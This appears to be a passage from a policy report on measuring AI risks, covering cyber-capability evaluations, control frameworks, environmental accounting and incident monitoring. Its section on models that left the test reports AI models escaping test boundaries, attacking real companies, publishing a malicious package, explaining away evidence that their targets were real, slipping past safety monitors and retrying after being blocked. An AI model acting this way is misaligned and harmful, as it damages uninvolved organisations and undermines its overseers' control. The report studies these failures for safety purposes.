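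In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or rising 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, with results near 100 per cent, and that the newest models were beginning to exceed the limits of AISI's evaluation framework. To estimate a time horizon, an evaluator needs tasks long enough for the model to fail a fifth of the time. If the model solves nearly all of them, the evaluator can say only that the horizon is longer than the tasks.

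The ranges have saturated as well. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer version then cleared every range AISI had at the time. AISI built harder ones in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models did so in every completed run, without human help.

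Zero Energy therefore distinguishes GPT-5.6 Sol from its two successors, but not the successors from each other. How precisely it measures the successors' reliability depends on the number of runs. Five successes out of five, for example, would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 55 per cent, since 0.55⁵ is about 5 per cent. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result reflects their underlying ability, not what a member of the public could obtain.

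Newer benchmarks leave more room for scores to improve, but each covers only part of an attack. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which gives a model a known vulnerability and measures whether it can develop a working exploit. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the model could have found the vulnerability itself. The two institutes published 95 per cent confidence intervals with the scores, which most benchmark papers omit.

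Internet access can also inflate a score. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved an exercise by finding the answer online, and one in which o3 did. An evaluator can prevent this by cutting off internet access, but that makes the test less realistic because a real attacker would have it.

### Models that left the test

In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that models had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. The accounts come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which also summarises OpenAI's case, and from UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Each time, the boundary between the test and the outside world failed for a different reason.

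| Organisation running or commissioning the test | How the models reached the internet | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The models exploited an unknown flaw to leave an isolated environment | They entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data |
| Anthropic | A misconfiguration left a partner's test environment connected | Claude models entered the systems of outside organisations |
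| UK AISI | The testers provided access, to match what an attacker would have | In a few runs, agents acted against real people and systems outside their task |

Meta confirmed a similar case, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google did too, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

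Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but it had not told them which systems they were allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. By the time of its first report, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the activity.

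Anthropic found these three incidents in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a check of 300 runs would have had little more than a 1 per cent chance of including an affected run. The six runs were not spread evenly, however, as four were of the same exercise. The review also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

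In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reason to think nothing was real. It revised this view in September and now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its targets are real, and partly to recklessness. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also concedes that it should not have used what Claude wrote to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

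The new reading is better supported because it rests on experiments as well as the models' written reasoning. It does not clear the people who set up the tests. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. Nobody had thought to test how a model would react to a broken boundary, and Anthropic's pre-release tests had shown no sign of misbehaviour this severe.

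AISI's incident is harder to attribute to a mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Such access may harm people who never agreed to take part, but a test without it may understate what a real attacker could do with the model. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests. It was able to resume most of the paused tests by 1 October.

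The boundary of a test therefore affects both the validity of the score and the safety of outsiders, and an evaluator has to consider both when choosing it. NIST's red-teaming action in the Profile lists kinds of attack but includes no instruction on isolating the system under test. This omission mattered less in 2024, when testers mostly typed prompts into chatbots, than it does now.

### The Cyber AI Profile and the control overlays

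NIST's newer security guidance is mainly about safeguards. Its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, published as a preliminary draft in December 2025 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The draft treats the two risks separately. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, and "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI. A third area, "Defend", covers using AI for defence.

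The Cybersecurity Framework lists 106 outcomes for an organisation to achieve, such as knowing which services it depends on. For each outcome and area, Megas and colleagues propose a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational) and add advice where AI makes a difference. Setting a risk tolerance, for instance, has priority 1 under "Thwart" and 2 under the other two areas. In many places the draft's only note is that standard cybersecurity practices apply, which supports NIST's view that much of cybersecurity carries over to AI.

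Megas and colleagues call the choice of priorities "a subjective exercise" based on observation and expert judgment. They rank the steps by priority but do not estimate how much risk each one removes. Their draft recommends "confidence thresholds" for deciding whether an AI tool's output is reliable enough to act on, but does not suggest a value. It also advises organisations to report on the effectiveness of AI-specific controls, which would require a way to measure it.

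The control overlays are meant to be more concrete. A control is a specific safeguard, such as giving each account only the access it needs, and NIST's catalogue SP 800-53 contains hundreds. An overlay selects and adapts controls for a particular setting. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes five overlays, for generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. They are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information.

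Both projects are unfinished. NIST is still reviewing comments on the draft profile, which it now calls the *Cyber SI Profile*, after three working sessions in April and May 2026. The overlay outline that NIST (2026) released in January covers predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applications, but not chatbots or agents. Companies may still feel pressure to follow the guidance early. The consultancy KPMG (2026) expects that regulators may treat the voluntary profile as a benchmark of diligence.

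### Checking controls when nobody can measure the risk

The case for this approach is that an auditor can check a control without knowing how likely an attack is to succeed. Suppose a company uses an agent to summarise emails, and the agent's account has no permission to make payments. A hijacked agent can't use that account to pay anyone, whether hijacking succeeds 1 per cent of the time or 81 per cent. The control limits the consequences, so the unknown probability matters less. Anthropic's incidents support the argument, because checking the test machines for an internet connection could have prevented them without anyone needing to understand how Claude reasons.

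A control can be in place and have little effect. OpenAI had isolated its test environment, but its models found a way out. Zero Energy's stronger controls did not stop two models from compromising the whole range.

The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own safeguards, which measured how many of a model's actions each safeguard caught. A checklist would have recorded only that the safeguards were present. Anthropic ran an existing monitor, designed to catch sabotage and unusually reckless actions, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent. Another safeguard, which blocks dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding tool, would have stopped 66 per cent of Mythos 5's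 actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's.

Even a blocking rate only partly measures effect. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and had to be blocked again. Two models with the same blocking rate could therefore do very different amounts of harm.

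The reply applies most strongly to controls that must recognise an attack, such as monitors and filters, and less to controls that remove an ability. An auditor can check that a system lacks permission to make payments by trying to make one with it, although a flaw in the software that enforces the permission could still let an attacker through. To test a monitor, the auditor needs people to try to get past it, and must report how many attempts they made.

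## Environmental impact: metering and life-cycle accounts

A company can meter the electricity its AI systems use without recruiting novices, hiring attackers or agreeing on a definition of harm. The units are also standard. Energy is measured in watt-hours (Wh) or kilowatt-hours (kWh), water in litres, and greenhouse gas emissions in grams or tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO₂e), which converts other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

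Published estimates of the environmental impact of one chatbot prompt have differed by a factor of ten or more. People disagree about the system boundary (which equipment and stages count) and about how to divide the use of shared machines among users. Outsiders also seldom see the meter readings.

### From the chip to the power station

Google has published one of the most detailed accounts of an AI service in ordinary use. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) metered the machines that run the company's Gemini assistant and calculated the environmental impact of a median text prompt in May 2025.

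| Item | Amount per median prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 Wh |
| Ordinary processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle machines held in reserve | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 Wh |
| Total energy | 0.24 Wh |
| Carbon from electricity (market-based) | 0.023 g CO₂e |
| Carbon mainly from making the hardware | 0.010 g CO₂e |
| Water for cooling at the data centre | 0.26 mL |
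| Water at power stations | Not counted |
| Training the model | Not counted |

AI chips have built-in energy counters, so many studies measure only the chips. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) metered a whole server and found that the chip counters missed 41 to 45 per cent of its energy. In Google's active machines, components other than the AI chips used only 30 per cent of the energy (0.06 of 0.20 Wh). A standard correction for the missing energy would therefore be wrong for at least one of these systems.

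An energy account has to allocate the energy used by idle machines. Google keeps spare machines running in case demand surges, and Elsworth and colleagues count the energy these machines use towards the model they are reserved for. An account also has to divide a busy server's energy among users, because the server handles several people's requests at once. When Luo and colleagues raised the load on their server from one request a second to 16, its power rose by only 16 per cent, and the energy per token fell from 2.96 to 0.92 joules. A user's share therefore depends on how many other people are using the server at the same time.

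To account for cooling and power conversion, engineers multiply the computing equipment's energy use by the data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the centre's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches the computers. Google's average PUE is 1.09, and multiplying the equipment's 0.22 Wh by 1.09 gives the total of 0.24 Wh.

On-site water use can be estimated from a similar ratio. Google's data centres consume 1.15 litres per kWh of computing energy, which gives about 0.25 mL for 0.22 Wh, close to the published figure. But many power stations also evaporate water for cooling, and *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports researchers' objection that counting this water would make the figure far higher. If the stations consumed 2 litres per kWh, for instance, they would add 0.48 mL and nearly triple the total.

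Leaving out the water used by power stations can also encourage the wrong change. A data centre that switches from water cooling to air cooling uses less water on site but usually more electricity, and an on-site account records only the water saved.

### Two carbon figures for the same electricity

Calculating the carbon emissions from a data centre's electricity use requires a figure for emissions per kWh, and there are two common ways to get one. The location-based method uses the average for the grid that supplies the data centre. The market-based method credits the company for clean energy it has contracted to buy, even if that energy is generated elsewhere or at a different time from when the data centre uses electricity.

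The choice of method makes a large difference to reported emissions. Google's emissions averaged 345 g of CO₂e per kWh in 2024 under the location-based method and 94 g under the market-based one. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported location-based emissions of 15.1 million tonnes and market-based emissions of 2.8 million tonnes for the electricity and other energy it bought in 2025.

Supporters of the market-based method argue that purchases pay for new wind and solar farms, which would barely change a location-based figure. Critics reply that a data centre running at night on a gas-heavy grid causes emissions whatever contracts its owner holds. A stricter version of the method counts only clean energy bought on the same grid for the same hour. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) applied this version to a Google data centre in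 windy Iowa, which cut the figure from 478 to 80 g per kWh.

Both figures are valid. The location-based figure is better for estimating how a data centre's demand affects the local grid, and the market-based figure is better for judging a company's energy purchasing, so a reader who sees only one needs to know which it is.

### Spreading manufacture and training over later use

Manufacturing a chip emits carbon, and assigning part of it to each prompt requires an assumption about how long the chip will be used. Assuming six years instead of four cuts each prompt's share by a third. In Google's account, hardware makes up about 30 per cent of the carbon per prompt, but it would make up only 11 per cent if emissions from electricity were calculated using the local grid's average.

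Making and discarding specialised hardware also causes environmental damage other than carbon emissions. *More than Carbon* (2025), a study of Nvidia's A100 chip from manufacture to disposal, criticises the "carbon tunnel vision" of accounts that ignore this damage.

Training uses energy once, and developers can spread that energy over every later use. Patterson and colleagues add the energy for training to the number of queries times the energy per query, then multiply the sum by the carbon per kWh. OpenAI's GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours to train. That adds 1.3 Wh to each query if the model answers a billion of them, several times Google's figure for answering a prompt, but only 0.013 Wh if it answers 100 billion. Nobody knows the total number of queries until the developer retires the model, and developers seldom publish it even then.

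*Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) cites estimates for two small open models, for which answering queries had used more energy than training after about 205 million and 593 million queries. Training may therefore account for the smaller share of a popular chatbot's energy use. Using more energy in training can even reduce the total. If training takes 10 per cent of a model's lifetime energy, doubling the training energy to cut the energy in use by 20 per cent lowers the total by 8 per cent.

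Anyone measuring a model's environmental impact must also decide whether to count failed runs and experiments. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) found that developing one language-processing model involved 4,789 training jobs, which together took about 2,000 times as long as a single run. Patterson and colleagues note that the largest runs are too expensive to repeat like this, and describe a case in which exploration used about as many resources as the final training. Depending on the project, the total could be twice that of the final run or thousands of times as much.

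### The 300 flights

The best-known figure for training came from an estimate of this exploratory work. The Profile compares training one large language model to 300 flights, and NIST linked to a paper by Strubell and colleagues for the comparison. They estimated 626,155 pounds of CO₂e (284 tonnes) for one project and 1,984 pounds for one passenger's return trip between New York and San Francisco. The project's emissions were therefore about 316 times the passenger's.

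The project was a neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many designs for a model, not the training of a single model. Strubell and colleagues listed training separately, at 192 pounds for the larger version of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. That is about a tenth of one passenger's trip. Each flight in the comparison is also one passenger's seat, not a whole aircraft. Patterson and colleagues put a whole jet's return trip at 180 tonnes, so 284 tonnes is about one and a half of those trips.

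Even the estimate for the search was much too high. Strubell and colleagues had no access to Google's records, so they worked from the published figure of 979 million training steps. The full-size model took 84 hours to run 300,000 steps on eight graphics chips, and at that speed the search would have taken 274,120 hours. They multiplied this time by the 1.515 kilowatts drawn by the chips and their host computer, by an average PUE of 1.58 and by the average US emissions per kWh.

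But the Google team had searched with a small stand-in model and scaled up only the best candidates. Patterson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, concluded that the estimate was 18.7 times too high for an average organisation and 88 times too high for Google, which had more efficient chips and data centres. Their corrected figure for Google was 3.2 tonnes. Their paper appeared in April 2021, more than three years before NIST published the Profile.

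But developers have since trained much larger models. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes, as much as more than 600 of the same passenger trips. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) quotes developers' own reports of 1,248 tonnes for Google's Gemma family of models and 11,390 tonnes for Meta's Llama 3 family. NIST's sentence misdescribed its source, but its number was too low for some of the large models of 2024.

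The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) still uses the old figure on its blog, giving both the 626,000 pounds and the 300 flights as the result of training "certain AI models".

### Google's prompt and Mistral's reply

In July 2025, a month before Google published its paper, the French developer Mistral AI released results from a life-cycle study of its Mistral Large 2 model. *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives figures for a 400-token reply from Mistral's assistant, Le Chat. Google's paper also gives a narrow version of its own figures, to match earlier studies.

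| | Google, narrow | Google, wide | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median text prompt | Median text prompt | 400-token reply |
| Energy | 0.10 Wh | 0.24 Wh | Not published |
| Carbon | 0.02 g CO₂e | 0.03 g CO₂e | 1.14 g CO₂e |
| Water | 0.12 mL | 0.26 mL | 45 mL |
| Carbon method for electricity | Market-based | Market-based | Location-based |
| Water included | Cooling on site | Cooling on site | Life-cycle consumption |

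Google's wide energy figure is 2.4 times its narrow one because the narrow figure covers only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres. Including all data centres raises the chips' energy from 0.10 to 0.14 Wh, and including energy used beyond the chips raises the total to 0.24 Wh.

The carbon and water figures for the narrow boundary are less reliable. Elsworth and colleagues give 0.02 g for carbon and 0.12 mL for water in a table, but 0.01 g and 0.15 mL in the text. Electricity accounts for 0.016 g of the table's carbon figure, which corresponds to 0.17 Wh at 94 g per kWh. The four energy components in the efficient data centres also add up to 0.17 Wh, so the table apparently uses the wide boundary for carbon and the narrow one for energy.

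As reported, Mistral's reply emits about 35 times as much carbon as Google's prompt and uses about 170 times as much water. Part of the carbon gap comes from accounting. At Google's location-based rate, 0.24 Wh of electricity would emit 0.083 g. Adding 0.010 g for hardware gives 0.093 g, which reduces the ratio to about 12.

Public data are too incomplete to remove the remaining differences. Google doesn't report the length of its median reply, which may be much shorter or longer than 400 tokens. Mistral doesn't report energy, and an estimate based on its carbon figure depends heavily on the grid. If all 1.14 g came from electricity, the reply would have used 23 Wh on a grid that emits 50 g per kWh, but 2.3 Wh on one that emits 500 g. Some of the carbon came from making servers, which lowers both figures by an unknown amount. Mistral also had to approximate the impact of making the chips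 it uses because no reliable inventory exists.

The water figures differ even more in what they cover. Elsworth and colleagues describe their 0.26 mL as orders of magnitude below earlier estimates, including Mistral's 45 mL, but they are comparing cooling water with consumption over a life cycle. Gemini may well be more efficient than Le Chat was, but these two studies can't establish that.

Mistral's larger figures are also hard to interpret. It lists 20,400 tonnes of CO₂e and 281,000 cubic metres of water under training, but describes them as the impact "after 18 months of usage" as of January 2025, though it had released the model only in July 2024. If the carbon figure covers training alone, it equals the emissions of about 18 billion replies. If it includes use, adding a share of it to each reply's emissions would count some emissions twice.

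### Long reasoning and agents

The energy used by a median text prompt is a poor guide to newer kinds of use, such as reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and agents, which call a model repeatedly while they work. Google still cited the May 2025 result in 2026, noting that the energy per prompt may change with new models and changes in how people use chatbots.

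Luo and colleagues measured the energy use of Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, on a server with two Nvidia chips. On problems from AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, each answer took 87 Wh with extended reasoning and 50 Wh without it. Extended reasoning used more energy because it produced 75 per cent more tokens, while energy per token differed by less than 1 per cent.

The average coding task for an agent used 2,989 kilojoules, or 830 Wh. The server drew about 1.4 kilowatts, so that is 35 minutes of running time. Later steps tended to use more energy, probably because the agent had a longer record of its own work to process. While the agent ran tests or searched files, the AI chips were nearly idle, but the rest of the server kept drawing power.

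The agent was the only job on the server when it used 830 Wh, so comparing that figure with Google's 0.24 Wh does not show that agents use 3,500 times as much energy. At the rate Luo and colleagues measured on a busy server, the same output of about 51,000 tokens would take only 13 Wh. That estimate is too low for an agent, which has to reread its growing record and wait for its tools, so an agent on a commercial service probably uses an amount between the two. The study covers 50 coding tasks on one server and leaves out the data centre's cooling.

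It is still a useful addition, because direct measurements are scarce. *Where Should Agents Live?*, which appeared in the same month, found no published measurement of a complete run by an open-weight agent. *KAIROS* (2026) cites earlier work that put agents' energy use at roughly 100 to 1,000 times that of a single exchange.

Agents also make the boundary harder to draw, because one request may involve several models, a search engine and another company's database. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that existing tracking software can't follow a task across all of these, and that no standard benchmark exists for agents' energy use. In November, *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) still listed dividing energy use among planning, retrieval, tools and communication as an open research question.

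### Ratings, standards and disclosure

Two public schemes measure open models under set conditions. AI Energy Score gives star ratings based mainly on the energy used by the AI chips when they process one request at a time. ML.ENERGY tries to imitate a busy service by processing requests in batches. Elsworth and colleagues found that published results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model ranged from about 580 to 3,600 prompts per kWh, or from 1.7 to 0.28 Wh per prompt. A rating can be fair if every model is tested under the same conditions, as in a fuel-economy test, but it does not predict the electricity bill of a company that runs the model differently.

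Outsiders can't meter closed models. Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reported in September that no AI company had published a comparison of its models' energy use. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* estimates closed models' energy use by measuring open models on known hardware and matching each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it. By its estimates, larger models such as Anthropic's Opus use, on average, nearly four times as much energy as smaller ones such as Haiku.

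The dashboard uses the same number of tokens for every model, so it leaves out the extra energy used by models that write longer answers. Its default settings are a PUE of 1.45 and electricity from gas at 640 g per kWh. With those settings, the 0.22 Wh that Google's machines use for a prompt would produce 0.20 g of emissions, about nine times Google's own figure for emissions from electricity. Users can change both settings. The comparison between models is probably more reliable than the absolute values.

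When developers don't disclose energy use, people rely on weak estimates. Luccioni and colleagues traced the common claim that a ChatGPT request uses 3 Wh to a remark by the chairman of Google's parent company that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Someone then multiplied Google's 2009 figure for a search, 0.3 Wh, by ten. Of 100 news articles the researchers checked, 53 gave the 3 Wh figure or the tenfold comparison. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of 0.34 Wh for an average prompt but did not say what it included.

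Disclosure has also become rarer. Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable models released since 2010 and found that direct reporting of energy or emissions peaked in 2022, at 10 per cent of that year's models. In May 2025, 84 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many language models, went to models with no usable environmental data.

General standards cover parts of the calculation. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define PUE and the ratio for cooling water. ISO/IEC 21031 (2024) gives a formula for the carbon intensity of software, which multiplies energy use by the grid's emissions rate, adds a share of the emissions from making the hardware, and divides by a unit such as one user or one query. Whoever applies the formula chooses the unit. ISO/IEC TR 20226, on the environmental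 sustainability of AI, is a technical report that sets no requirements. Mistral followed ISO's life-cycle standards, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol and a French method for "frugal AI", but called its study a first approximation because no standard exists for language models.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy use, as The Decoder noted in its coverage of Mistral's study. The figure can be known or estimated, and a developer that doesn't know it may base it on the computing resources used. Regulators can request the documents, but the public can't. Energy use is also a factor in deciding whether a model poses a "systemic risk", though there it indicates how much computing went into training rather than environmental harm.

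The documentation duty gives regulators better access to data but doesn't settle what the accounts must include. The Act allows the European Commission to specify methods of measurement and calculation so that the documents are comparable. Such a convention would help more than better meters, but NIST is unlikely to produce one while it is under instruction to remove references to climate change from the AI RMF.

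### Efficiency per query or total consumption

A developer that agreed to every convention would still have to choose what to measure. Energy per query is the natural choice for a buyer comparing two services or an engineer checking whether a change saved energy. Both can act on it, and it does not rise just because more people use the service. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by Google's median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mostly through better models, an improvement that a company-wide total would have hidden.

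But environmental impact depends on total energy and water use. If energy per prompt falls 33-fold while the number of prompts rises 40-fold, total energy use rises 21 per cent. Google's electricity use rose 37 per cent in 2025 and its water consumption rose 34 per cent, to 10.9 billion gallons, even as its data centres became more efficient, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

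Totals also depend on which emissions are counted. ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”* reports a 2 per cent fall in 2025 in emissions from Google's own operations and purchased electricity, which excludes its supply chain. Axios reports an 18 per cent rise in Google's greenhouse gas emissions, driven largely by the manufacture of AI hardware. A company total also combines AI with the company's other activities, so it can't be used to work out how much of the rise AI caused.

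Readers also cannot calculate Google's total water consumption from its figure for the median prompt. A billion such prompts a day would use about 95 million litres of cooling water a year, roughly 0.2 per cent of the total. The rest goes to training, video, search, cloud customers and other uses, and readers cannot work out each one's share from the prompt figure.

The median also does not reflect heavy use. If 90 prompts use 0.2 Wh each and ten use 5 Wh each, the median is 0.2 Wh and the mean is 0.68 Wh, but only the mean gives the correct total when multiplied by 100. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few extreme prompts can distort the mean. That is reasonable for describing a typical user, but extreme prompts matter most for environmental impact. Their method also ranks the models behind Gemini by average energy per prompt and reports the average for the model that serves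 the middle prompt. The figure could therefore drop sharply if Google moves ordinary prompts to a smaller model, even if heavy prompts use as much energy as before.

NIST defined the risk as the effects of heavy computing on ecosystems, which total consumption measures better than efficiency does, though efficiency helps explain why consumption changes. Mistral proposes that developers report the total impact of training and the impact of each use. If they also reported the number of uses, outsiders could calculate the total impact of use and add it to that of training. For agents, energy per completed task would be more useful than energy per query, since an agent that succeeds half the time uses twice as much energy per success as per attempt.

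Carbone 4, the consultancy that worked on Mistral's study, also wants AI companies to account for the activities their products encourage, which may be highly polluting. Others count the benefits, and one consulting firm estimates that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10 per cent. Luccioni and colleagues object that this estimate extrapolates from experience with individual clients to the whole planet without a proper baseline. Counting the harms also requires a baseline, such as an estimate of how much an oil company would have produced without the software.

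A company-wide total can also be too coarse for water use, because a litre matters more in a dry region than in a wet one, whereas carbon has the same effect wherever a data centre emits it. A local water authority needs to know how much each data centre will take from the local supply in the driest month, and neither a global total nor a figure of five drops per prompt provides that.

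## Evidence from systems in use

Nobody can directly measure most of the harm AI systems cause after release, although a water authority can meter how much water a data centre takes. Evidence of this harm comes from usage logs, complaints, lawsuits, news stories and investigations, and each source leaves out many cases.

### What observation adds and what it lacks

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes first-order effects of AI, which are its immediate outputs, from second-order effects, which are the longer-term consequences of using it. For example, a false statement in a summary of a patient's records is a first-order effect, and a doctor prescribing the wrong drug because of it is a second-order effect. Benchmarks measure only first-order effects, so researchers have to watch people using the system to study second-order effects. Schwartz and colleagues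 recommend following red-teaming with field tests to learn how common the failures are in regular use.

Observation can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. But observers usually don't know the total number of uses. Ten complaints about a chatbot are worrying in 1,000 conversations but much less so in 10 million. Observers usually lack a comparison group too. If people who use a chatbot for their tax returns make more mistakes than other people, the chatbot may have misled them, or they may have turned to it because their taxes were complicated. And people can report only the harms that they notice and connect with AI.

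The number of reports is the product of the number of uses, the rate of harm and the share of harms that someone reports. These invented figures show what can happen when all three change.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 40 million |
| Harmful answers per million conversations | 20 | 10 |
| Harmful answers | 200 | 400 |
| Share that someone reports | 5% | 10% |
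| Reports | 10 | 40 |

Reports quadrupled even though each conversation became half as risky. The total number of harmful answers doubled, so the public was not better off. Someone deciding whether to use the chatbot needs to know the risk per conversation, while a regulator may care more about the total. Neither can work out the figure they need from the reports alone.

### NIST AI 800-4

NIST's main publication on this kind of evidence is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), which CAISI released on 9 March 2026. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three online workshops in April and May 2025. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks and excerpts from the papers by theme. The document gives a total of more than 250 participants, but its attendance figures for the three workshops add up to 216.

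| Type of monitoring | What it checks | A gap or barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Few established baselines, or thresholds for taking action |
| Operational | Whether service is consistent | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Whether the system is transparent to people and its outputs are good | Little knowledge of who the users are and what they intend |
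| Security | Whether attackers can exploit or misuse the system | Systems that behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Little tracking of breaches of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system promotes human flourishing | Incident logs that miss harm spread over thousands of people |

Other problems affect every type of monitoring. Participants complained that they lacked trusted monitoring standards and clear guidance on what to do when they found a fault. A developer may not know how its customers use a model, and the customers can't see inside it. Activity logs could help both, but they may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. Companies also have little incentive to publicise their failures.

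Asking users for feedback only partly helps. One participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, which would make a system look worse than it is. Feedback can also make a system look better than it is, because people who don't realise it has harmed them won't complain.

The workshops and papers show what specialists find difficult, but not how often each problem occurs or how much harm it causes. Rao and colleagues considered only papers released by June 2025, so the evidence is older than the publication date suggests. None of their six categories is specifically about bias or environmental impact. They covered only AI systems and the components that interact directly with them, which excludes most of what a regional water authority would want to know.

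### Incident databases and the mechanisms of harm

The best-known public record is the AI Incident Database (AIID), a non-profit project that has collected cases of harm and near misses since November 2020. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs another, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has an AI Incident Tracker. Rao and colleagues cite a finding that each database uses its own criteria, so the totals are not comparable.

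Statisticians can sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases are on neither. Suppose one database has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 60 appear in both. The first contains 60 of the second's 150, or 40 per cent. If it also contains 40 per cent of all incidents, the total is 200 ÷ 0.4, or 500. This works only if appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. AI incident databases rely heavily on news coverage, so a famous case will probably be in all of them and an obscure one in none, and the estimate will be too low.

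*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) used the AIID to study how harm occurs. Hoffmann, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, derived six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that the centre had already analysed. She then checked them against a random sample of 200 incidents from the database.

Three of the mechanisms involve intent to harm. In harm by design, a developer builds a system for a harmful purpose, such as an app that makes fake nude pictures of real people. In misuse, someone uses a system for a harmful purpose that its developer did not intend. The third is an attack on an AI system. The unintentional mechanisms are AI failures (including errors and biased output), failures of human oversight, and integration harm, in which a system works as intended but causes harm in the setting where people use it.

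In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had paid someone else to take their English test. Over three years, the software flagged 97 per cent of recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, yet they invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the government cancelled visas as a result. Testing the software alone could have revealed its high error rate, but not that the staff would fail to correct it.

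Integration harm can occur even when the technology is accurate. In Chicago, a system that detects the sound of gunfire led to about 70 police dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911. Comparing response times across the city revealed this delay, which a test of how well the microphones recognised gunshots would have missed.

AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents in the random sample, or 44.5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 38 to 51 per cent, but it applies only to incidents in the AIID. The proportion among all harm from AI could be very different, because journalists tend to cover dramatic cases. In another 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one for a harmful purpose. The distinction matters for prevention because safeguards on a commercial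 chatbot won't stop a criminal who has built a separate system.

Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm correlates only weakly with a model's capabilities. Her cases show that simple systems can do serious harm, so a capability test can't be the only check. But she did not calculate a correlation, which would require knowing how widely people used each system. A simple tool may have caused more recorded incidents than a powerful new model because people have used it for ten years. Her brief also predates the 2026 incidents in which models broke into real systems during tests, a task that required considerable skill.

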